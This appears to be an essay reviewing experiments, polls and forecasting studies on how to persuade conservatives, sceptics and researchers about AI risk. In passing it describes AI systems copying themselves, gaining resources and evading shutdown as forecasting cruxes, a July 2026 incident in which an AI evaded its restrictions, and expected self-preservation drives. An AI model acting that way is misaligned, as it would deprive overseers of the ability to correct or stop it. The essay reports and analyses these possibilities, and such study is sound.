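AE Studio and Geoffrey Miller both assumed that conservatives would take the danger from AI more seriously if warnings connected it with things they already cared about, such as American power or family life. Researchers can test this by giving similar groups the same warning framed around different themes. Few such tests seem to exist for AI, so most of the evidence comes from messages about the environment, where psychologists have tried this technique for more than a decade.

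### An arms race described three ways

The clearest test of security themes for AI comes from an old survey of 2,000 Americans, which Zhang and Dafoe ran for GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance. All respondents read that leading analysts saw an "AI arms race" beginning, with America and China investing billions of dollars in AI for uses such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more, and the others each read one of three additions, chosen at random.

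In the nationalist text, military and technology leaders called for much more government investment to stay ahead of China, and a leaked official memo compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project. The text on war risks warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military systems they couldn't understand or control, and that an accident could escalate to nuclear war. It ended with Elon Musk's view that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The "common humanity" text repeated the warning word for word, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but thought researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

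People then rated two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this worsens the arms race. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China on the dangers, even if it has to give up some of its advantages.

| Text | People | Invest more: agree / disagree | Cooperate: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race only (control) | 510 | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
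| Nationalist | 505 | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| War risks | 493 | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

The nationalist text had no detectable effect, despite its nuclear comparison. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is around six points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The text on war risks did reduce support for military investment. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the decrease as 27%, which can't mean percentage points because the share who agreed fell only from 49% to 46%. It may mean a proportional fall in the average score. On the researchers' scale from −2 to 2, the average calculated from the published answers was roughly 0.62 for the control group and 0.43 for people who read about war risks, excluding those who didn't know. A difference at least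 that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time in a single comparison. But the experiment tested three texts on two statements, and the chance that at least one of the six comparisons would give a result this strong is about 9%.

Readers of the common humanity text saw the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation, but their support for military investment didn't fall, which is another reason for doubt. Perhaps Musk's talk of a world war, not the warning, lowered support, or Hawking's reassurance cancelled the warning's effect, or the result was due to chance.

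GovAI also found almost no correlation (−0.05) between answers to the two statements, so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who warns about an arms race has to explain the trade-off between the two policies. That would be hard for AE Studio to do, because it attracted Republicans by telling them there was no trade-off between safety and winning.

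Even the control group read about an arms race with China, so the experiment compares one security message with another and can't show whether a security theme works better than none. It measured support for policies and didn't ask how likely people thought a catastrophe was. GovAI reports the effects for the whole sample, not by party, and the groups were too small to say much about Republicans alone. If a third of each group were Republicans, the margin of error on the difference between Republicans in any two groups would be about 11 points. The survey came out almost four years before ChatGPT and long before Musk campaigned for Trump, so a quotation from him would probably affect each party differently now.

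### What the China argument does to support for limits

Pollsters have since asked related questions about China, though without randomly assigning respondents to groups. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked Americans twice whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it. At first 66% preferred to limit it and 19% to allow it, with little difference between Republicans and Democrats. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% preferred to limit it and 33% to allow it.

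Some of that change could come from people who guessed the pollster's purpose or answered carelessly the second time. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain it, because if one person in seven chose at random among limits, speed and no opinion, the 66% would fall only to about 61%. The poll is therefore fair evidence that talk of China weakens support for limits, although half of the sample still wanted them afterwards.

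Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist text had no such effect, but their control group already had China in mind, whereas respondents to the conservative poll answered its question once before the threat was mentioned. The first mention of China may produce most of the effect, and further argument may add little.

The poll didn't measure whether people had become more or less worried about losing control of AI, but 43% thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. A security message can therefore leave people more alarmed about AI without making them doubt that its owners would control it.

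In two polls, most voters preferred caution on AI even when the question raised competition with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Change Research, reports that in April 2026 most voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it, even with that trade-off in the question. These results suggest that the China argument reduces support for regulation but still leaves a majority in favour.

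AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll in which Republicans supported two national-security measures more than Democrats did. Controls on exporting AI to adversaries had the support of 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats, and national-security testing of the most capable models had the support of 65% and 56%. But mandatory safety testing before release, which was described without the national-security label, had 72% support in both parties. Republicans therefore supported testing no more when it carried the security label, and the party gap appeared because Democrats supported it much less. The two testing questions may have differed in other ways, and Republicans may have objected to the federal government running the national-security tests. A pollster could isolate the label's effect by giving each wording to a random half of the sample.

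People can still favour international rules when the subject is military AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people evaluated sets of rules whose features varied at random. They generally preferred international rules to national ones, and the preference was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. American Republicans may be an exception. In a Fox News poll of May 2026, 6 in 10 Republicans wanted America to act independently on AI, while 6 in 10 Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries.

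Legislators may respond to the China argument differently from voters. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating leadership in AI as national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because it turns a choice among reasonable policies into a matter of national survival. Members of Congress don't all draw that conclusion, and ArcaMax reports that both parties use the idea of a race with China to justify very different policies. Andy Barr, a Republican from Kentucky, told a House hearing that America was close to losing the race because China was building new coal-fired power plants. Persuading a legislator that AI is a security matter could therefore lead to more power stations and no new safety rules.

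None of these experiments and polls tested deterrence or MAIM by name, so they can't show whether the prospect of states sabotaging each other's AI projects would make a sceptic want a treaty or better-defended data centres. Trump voters liked the Seismic Foundation's messages about weapons, but those messages contained no proposal for restraining rivals, so that result isn't evidence on this question either.

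### Moral reframing and the environment

Moral reframing means arguing from the audience's own values, which takes more than mentioning a country they dislike, such as China. It draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong by at least five kinds of concern: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals care more than conservatives about harm and fairness, and less about loyalty, authority and purity. On this theory, a conservative may reject a cause because its supporters describe it only in terms of harm, and may accept it when someone describes it in other terms.

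In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) found that liberals thought less of a man who threw a plastic bottle away instead of recycling it, while conservatives' opinion of him hardly changed. They also had coders rate 232 newspaper opinion pieces about the environment, and found more language about harm than about any other value and the least about purity.

They then ran an experiment with 308 people recruited online. Some read about the destruction of nature and the need to care for it, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren reef and cracked earth. Others read about contamination and the need to purify the environment, with pictures of smog, a forest full of rubbish and someone drinking dirty water. A control group read a history of neckties.

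Compared with the text on neckties, the purity message raised conservatives' environmental concern by 0.39 points, on a measure where group averages lay between 2.5 and 5. It raised their belief in global warming by 0.42 and their support for environmental laws by 0.29, though the effect on support for laws narrowly missed statistical significance. Liberals' environmental concern was about the same whichever text they read. After the purity message, conservatives and liberals no longer differed detectably in environmental concern or support for laws, although they still differed somewhat in their belief in global warming.

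The purity message beat the harm message by a wider margin, 0.56 to 0.64 points. But between a third and a half of that margin arose because conservatives who read about harm scored lower than those who read about neckties, perhaps by chance. A campaigner who has no message at present should expect a gain closer to the purity message's smaller margin over the necktie text.

The conservatives in these results were also close to the political centre. Feinberg and Willer estimated the effect for someone one standard deviation to the right of the average in their mostly liberal sample. That person scores about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), where 4 is the midpoint. If the answers followed a bell curve, only about one person in seven chose 5 or higher, or roughly 14 people for each text. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about committed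 conservatives, the people AE Studio and Miller were addressing.

It is also unclear why the purity message worked. Conservatives who read it felt more disgust than those who read about harm, and the researchers' analysis suggests that disgust explains part of the effect. They also mention that readers may have found an argument from their own values more logical, or assumed that the writer was a fellow conservative. The second possibility would support AE Studio's advice to send real conservatives. A simpler explanation is that dirty drinking water is a closer and more familiar problem than a dying reef, whatever a person's values.

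Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden extended the idea to climate change. OSU-Cascades' *Framing discourse around conservative values shifts climate change attitudes* reports that messages built on conservative values changed conservatives' opinions. One of their experiments also found some effect on donations to an environmental charity, which is better evidence than a survey answer because donors give up money. Reynolds (2024), in *Here's why we should frame being green as red, white, and blue*, describes later research in which appeals to patriotism and to preserving the status quo encouraged climate action across the political spectrum.

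Related findings have been less reliable. In 2016 Baldwin and Lammers reported that conservatives respond better to environmental messages about restoring the past than to those about the future, but other researchers later failed to reproduce some of their results.

A larger set of experiments challenges the idea that conservatives need different moral arguments. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), which is not yet peer-reviewed, tested climate messages on 3,455 people in three experiments. Care and compassion was the top moral value for most conservatives and most liberals. This is compatible with the older theory, because conservatives can care far more about purity than liberals do and still put care first. For example, conservatives might rate care at 5 out of 6 and purity at 4, while liberals rate care at 5.5 and purity at 2.

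Messages that matched a person's own top value modestly increased concern and policy support across the political spectrum. When the researchers wrongly assumed what someone's top value was, the message backfired among moderates and conservatives. Sending every Republican the same message about purity or tradition could therefore backfire. This finding doesn't explain why the purity message worked better than the harm message among Feinberg and Willer's conservatives. The studies used different samples and texts, and either could be the reason.

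### Climate change as a security threat

Security messages have had mixed results on climate change too. In an experiment that Myers, Nisbet and colleagues published in 2012, Americans read an article that presented climate change as a problem for the environment, public health or national security. The health article was best at making readers hopeful. The security article seemed to backfire among readers who already doubted or dismissed climate change, because it tended to make them angry.

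The researchers measured emotional reactions, so the result doesn't show that the article changed anyone's mind about climate policy. But the people who became angry were the sceptics whom a security theme is supposed to attract. They may have felt that someone was using their respect for the armed forces to win them over to a cause they had already rejected. One reader of Miller's talk similarly complained of manipulation.

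### What carries over to AI

Climate change was already a partisan subject when psychologists began these experiments. Rode and Ditto (2021) note that party and ideology are among the best predictors of whether someone plays down the problem, and that conservatives' disbelief often persists despite new information. Opinion about AI is less settled. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that ideology made no difference to support for regulation. Party did matter in an American survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, but majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

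This should make conservatives easier to persuade about AI than about climate change, since fewer of them have already rejected the cause. It also limits how much moral reframing can add. In Feinberg and Willer's experiment, reframing mainly brought conservatives up to the liberals' level. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 82% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, so even a perfect message could add only a few points before the parties were level. Reframing could achieve more on extinction itself, where YouGov found a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives, and on costly measures such as a pause.

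That agreement may not last. According to Rode and Ditto, conservatives and liberals both supported the Green New Deal, a set of climate policies, when it was new, but conservatives later turned against it. A single-session experiment in the early months would have missed this change. If AI regulation becomes a Democratic cause, a message that persuades Republicans today could fail with them next year.

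Conservative values also support restraint on AI less clearly than they support a cleaner environment. An appeal to purity is unlikely to make anyone favour pollution, but an appeal to patriotism could lead a voter to support controls on a dangerous technology or to want America to build it first. The success of patriotic climate messages is therefore weak evidence for patriotic warnings about AI. Miller's arguments about family and faith are closer to the purity message, because few people who see AI as a false god would want America to build it before China does.

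Many sceptics doubt the facts as well as the values. Feinberg and Willer's purity message raised belief in global warming, so moral language can change what people say about facts. But their participants had heard about global warming for years, whereas many AI sceptics have yet to hear why AI might be an existential risk. The participants may also have been signalling more sympathy for environmentalists rather than reporting a change in belief.

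### An experiment that would answer the question

A good experiment would test these rival ideas together, using five randomly chosen groups. All the warnings would give the same explanation of how people could lose control of AI and would be similar in length.

| Text | What it adds to the shared explanation | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated article | No warning and no explanation | The starting point for comparison |
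| Plain warning | A neutral example | Whether the explanation persuades by itself |
| Race with China | An uncontrolled system would endanger America whoever built it | Whether a rival makes people want controls or speed |
| Deterrence | States could threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects | Whether MAIM makes the danger more believable |
| Conservative values | A duty to protect family, faith and inherited institutions | Whether moral reframing works on AI |

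The unrelated article must not mention China, or the experiment would repeat the main weakness of Zhang and Dafoe's. The researchers should also write several versions of each warning, so that the result doesn't depend on a single sentence.

All participants would estimate the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent loss of human control, say how worried they are, and rank AI against issues such as inflation and crime. They would then rate five policies: mandatory testing, a pause, an agreement with China, sabotage of foreign projects, and faster American development. Without the last two, researchers could mistake a message that makes people want to race for one that makes them cautious. Participants could also choose whether to send a real message to their representative.

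The sample has to be large because the experiment must detect an effect among conservatives alone. In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 44% to 49%, the researchers would need about 1,560 Republicans in each of the five groups, or 7,800 in all. An equal number of Democrats would bring the total to 15,600. Detecting a ten-point rise would require only about 390 people from each party in each group, but few of the experiments on AI risk or climate change give reason to expect an effect that large.

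Showing that a theme works better on Republicans than on Democrats is harder still. The researchers would be comparing two effects, each with its own error, so they would need about twice as many people to detect a five-point difference between the parties. They could reduce that number by asking everyone the main questions a week before the experiment. If people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7, the researchers would need about half as many people. The early survey could also record party, ideology and each person's most important moral values, so that the researchers could check whether mismatched messages backfire on AI as they did on climate change.

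A follow-up after a month would add to the cost. If three in ten people dropped out, the researchers would need to start with about 2,230 people from each party in each group to keep the same statistical power without the early survey. After people had answered the follow-up questions, a random half could read the best argument for racing China and answer again. Republican voters will hear that argument in any real campaign, so a warning that loses its effect as soon as they read it would be of little use to an advocate.

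## Long arguments with experts, forecasters and live audiences

Most of the experiments on AI risk gave people a few minutes of reading, and a sceptic could fairly say that nobody should change their mind about human extinction that fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran much longer, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to convince each other. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record of predicting events, mostly political ones less than two years ahead. The other 89 were experts.

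The organisers gave participants an incentive to write explanations that would make other people's forecasts more accurate, but neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

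Some readers of the results thought the superforecasters might never have heard the case for AI risk put well. AI was one of about a dozen subjects, the discussion tailed off, and few of the experts seemed to know much about machine learning. The institute designed a second study partly to test this explanation.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this second study, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom the organisers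 expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested the first candidates.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. A moderator usually joined the call. Most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

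| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians narrowed from about 25 points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without arguing with the sceptics. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, which is why their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

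This was an unusually hard test of persuasion, because every sceptic had already been through the tournament and still gave an estimate below 1%. Anyone its arguments had persuaded would not have qualified. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary doubters who have never heard the case, but it does suggest that more hours of argument have almost no effect on some sceptics.

Disappointing results are common in adversarial collaborations. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a study together and look at the data, but no experiment can show what will happen in 2100.

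The definition of catastrophe also contributed to the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues counted extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. They did not count a future in which billions of people survive under AI systems that nobody can correct. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had moved some probability from catastrophe to this kind of "takeover". The definition explains only part of the gap, because the groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic put the probability at 1% and the median concerned participant at 32%.

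The two groups' longer-term forecasts were similar. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

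A campaigner who met one of these sceptics would waste time arguing that AI will become powerful, or even that it could end badly. The campaigner might not need to raise their estimate of the risk either. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote. Another thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. The study didn't measure support for policies, so it can't show how many sceptics would have backed a testing law while still thinking catastrophe very unlikely.

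### Events that would change their minds

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", events observable by 2030 that would change someone's estimate of the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. For each of the best few dozen, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. That case contributes 0.35 × 28, or 9.8 points, to her 20%. The remaining 10.2 points must come from the other 65% of cases, so her estimate if AI doesn't do this by 2030 is 10.2 ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%. A good crux is an event that has a fair chance of happening and would change her estimate a lot.

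The same arithmetic limits how far a firm sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a more than 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% averages out to 0.1% even if their estimate otherwise falls to zero. So a sceptic who says that nothing is likely to change their mind by 2030 may simply be reasoning consistently.

The table gives the median answers for some of the events. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't fit together exactly as Alice's numbers do. Before considering any of these events, the median sceptic gave 0.1% and the median concerned participant 25%.

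| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
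| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two great powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| America requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 0.1% | 80% | 21% |
| American growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

The first event was expected to narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only by about 5% for a typical pair of opponents, from 22.7 points to 21.5. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. The concerned group already half expected it, so they would learn more if it did not happen.

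A theoretical solution to alignment would almost end the concerned group's fears, but it would not affect the sceptics, because they had never been worried for theoretical reasons. The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations, such as a developer having to shut down an expensive system because it sought power. Faster economic growth, which is often raised in public debate, would not change the median person's view in either group.

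For both groups, the most informative event due by 2030 was a change of mind among people like themselves. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if superforecasters did, but wouldn't change their view at all if alignment researchers became calmer. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that this reflects evidence more than loyalty, since someone who trusts a group's judgement will assume that it had a good reason to change. Either way, AE Studio's advice to send real conservatives to talk to conservatives may apply to forecasters too.

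Better cruxes may exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional trees* describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters and gives initial evidence that structured interviews can produce more informative questions than the usual methods.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Nearly all the cruxes stay open until 2030, so it is too early to say which group judged them better. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the sort of demonstration the sceptics had asked for, but it doesn't settle the first crux. For that, METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would have to conclude that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off "in the wild". The attack did not show the last of these, because OpenAI was able to stop its test runs.

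Because of the wording, a sceptic and a worried researcher could also watch the same test in 2030 and each claim to have been right. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether a system would count as evading shutdown if its copies merely restarted one another, or whether it would have to infiltrate secure private computers, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers.

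By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more.

| AI result that occurred | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
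| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. A fair figure for their overall advantage is nearer that range than the roughly 65-fold figure that comes from multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying assumes the results were unrelated, but one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, probably explains all four. Even the experts forecast the Olympiad result poorly, giving it only 8.6%.

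The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The institute also found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the track record doesn't show whom to believe about extinction. But these questions are a weak test for AI in particular, because skill at predicting the price of hydrogen has little to do with understanding machine learning.

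The errors about AI also don't refute the sceptics in the second study. These sceptics already expected AI to surpass people at most mental work by 2100, so learning that it will happen sooner removes only one of their reasons for calm. Their other reasons were that killing everyone is very difficult and that people would respond to early signs of danger.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

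Kestin and Soares found that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both surveys. That exaggerates the change, because the median moved up by just one answer range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

The people who had known least about the subject moved most.

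| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Two people account for the whole fall among the experts, so it may be due to chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to appreciate the objections, such as the one about language models. The rest of the pattern is stronger, and is what one would expect if newcomers learned something that the others already knew. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just found the talk a revelation might underestimate how much they had known before it, which would create some of the pattern by itself.

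More importantly, the newcomers weren't sceptics. Familiarity had no significant relation to people's estimates before the talk, so those who knew little started about as high as everyone else, at around 50%. The survey labelled the middle range "roughly a coin flip", a natural choice for someone with no idea. The talk may have convinced many of these undecided people, but that is easier than convincing someone who has thought about extinction and put its probability at 1%.

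People who attend a talk about a book with that title are probably either already worried or curious enough to be open to persuasion. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares note that 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence in 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and 13 were retired. After the event 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. The survey had no question about politics, and a Harvard book talk probably attracts few conservatives.

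People also chose whether to answer the second survey. Forty others answered only the first, perhaps because they were unimpressed or had to leave. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise falls from about six points to about four.

The organisers of a popular event could improve on this by allotting seats by lottery and surveying the people who missed out as a control group, but everyone in that group would still have wanted to come. To learn how such a talk affects sceptics, a researcher would have to recruit sceptics and pay a random half of them to attend.

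### What AI researchers find convincing

Field found two broad outlooks among people who build AI for a living. Some see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The rest see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than software, and expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

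Among all 111 specialists, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals, 35% that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and 51% that drives for self-preservation will emerge. Field inferred the two groups from correlations between answers, and he counted correlations as low as 0.25, which means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another. Many specialists probably hold a mixture of views, so "outlook" describes each group better than "camp".

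The best evidence for Field's view that better explanations might reduce scepticism concerns familiarity with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the concept fairly well, 15% believed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 people knew it that well, and almost all the safety researchers in the sample rejected the off-switch claim. If eight of the 25 were safety researchers and none agreed with the claim, the figure for the rest would be about 24%. That is still lower than 41%, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

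Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022 and, according to Field, found that machine-learning researchers preferred material that was written by other machine-learning researchers and was more technical and less philosophical. This was before ChatGPT, and the preference doesn't show that the material changed their minds.

Field likens his two outlooks to a divide described by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. In Steinhardt's account, people who take an engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while those who take a philosophical approach start from the limit of very advanced systems and reason back. An engineer may reject a thought experiment about superintelligence without finding a mistake in it, because such reasoning usually goes wrong in engineering.

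Since then, researchers' views seem to have changed mostly because of events. Field notes that the release of ChatGPT significantly altered how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI. An engineer who dismisses a thought experiment about a machine that evades its restrictions has less reason to dismiss a real machine that did so in July 2026, though the effect of that incident on researchers' estimates needs to be measured.

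### Missing information or different assumptions

If sceptics mainly lack information, a proper explanation of the argument should make them more worried. Newcomers should move more than people who know the subject, and two groups who exchange everything they know should end up close together. The Harvard audience fits the prediction about newcomers, but the groups in both of the Forecasting Research Institute's studies did not end up close together.

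Rosenberg and colleagues checked whether the two sides had understood each other by asking everyone to list the best arguments for each position. The two sides' lists largely matched. Sceptics could explain that alignment is difficult, that progress is fast and that competition discourages caution. Concerned participants could explain that extinction requires many things to go wrong and that the evidence is mostly theoretical.

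A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the concerned group's list began with the claim that *survival* requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' version left this out. The estimate depends heavily on whether one treats extinction or survival as the outcome that requires many steps. Suppose extinction takes six steps, each with a one-in-three chance once the previous ones have happened. Its probability is (1/3)⁶, or about 0.14%. Now suppose survival takes six steps, each 95% likely. The chance of survival is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, which leaves 26% for catastrophe. These invented numbers nearly reproduce the two groups' estimates, and neither calculation assumes anything that sounds extreme at any step. The sceptics may have missed something, although Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned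 participant making the point.

The other explanation is that people start with different assumptions about how the world changes. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future are usually wrong. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both groups appealed to history, but there is no way to tell from history which comparison to use.

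The sceptics' assumption has a decent record. In the tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. But superforecasters underestimated the speed of events most on AI, so the assumption may be least reliable there.

One reader of the institute's summary argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the past can't supply an example, so the concerned group may favour long arguments because of what they are predicting rather than their temperament. A second reader agreed, but said that an argument that fails to move smart people with a good record of prediction is probably not good enough, especially when the people making it would be among the most important in history if they were right. This is a reasonable warning about bias, but the objection is weaker because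 superforecasters have shown their skill on politics over a year or two, and have not shown the same skill over decades or on AI.

People who start from different assumptions can still change their minds. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% sees evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their estimate rises to about 1%, still far below the concerned group's 25%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 9%. On this account, a campaigner's first demonstration would barely change poll results, but that wouldn't mean it had failed.

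Koçak and colleagues divide disagreements about AI risk into those about definitions, facts, causal claims and morals. Disagreements that come from missing facts are the easiest to address. A causal assumption, such as that institutions usually respond in time, draws on a person's experience of the world, to which an essay adds very little.

Some sceptics may lack information while others start from different assumptions, and a researcher could test which is true of whom. The researcher would first ask sceptics to write down the best case for existential risk from AI. A random half would then get a clear explanation of how people could lose control of AI, and the other half an account of an incident in which an AI system evaded its restrictions. If sceptics lack information, the explanation should work best on people who couldn't state the case. If they start from different assumptions, people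 who stated it well should ignore the explanation and respond, if at all, to the incident.
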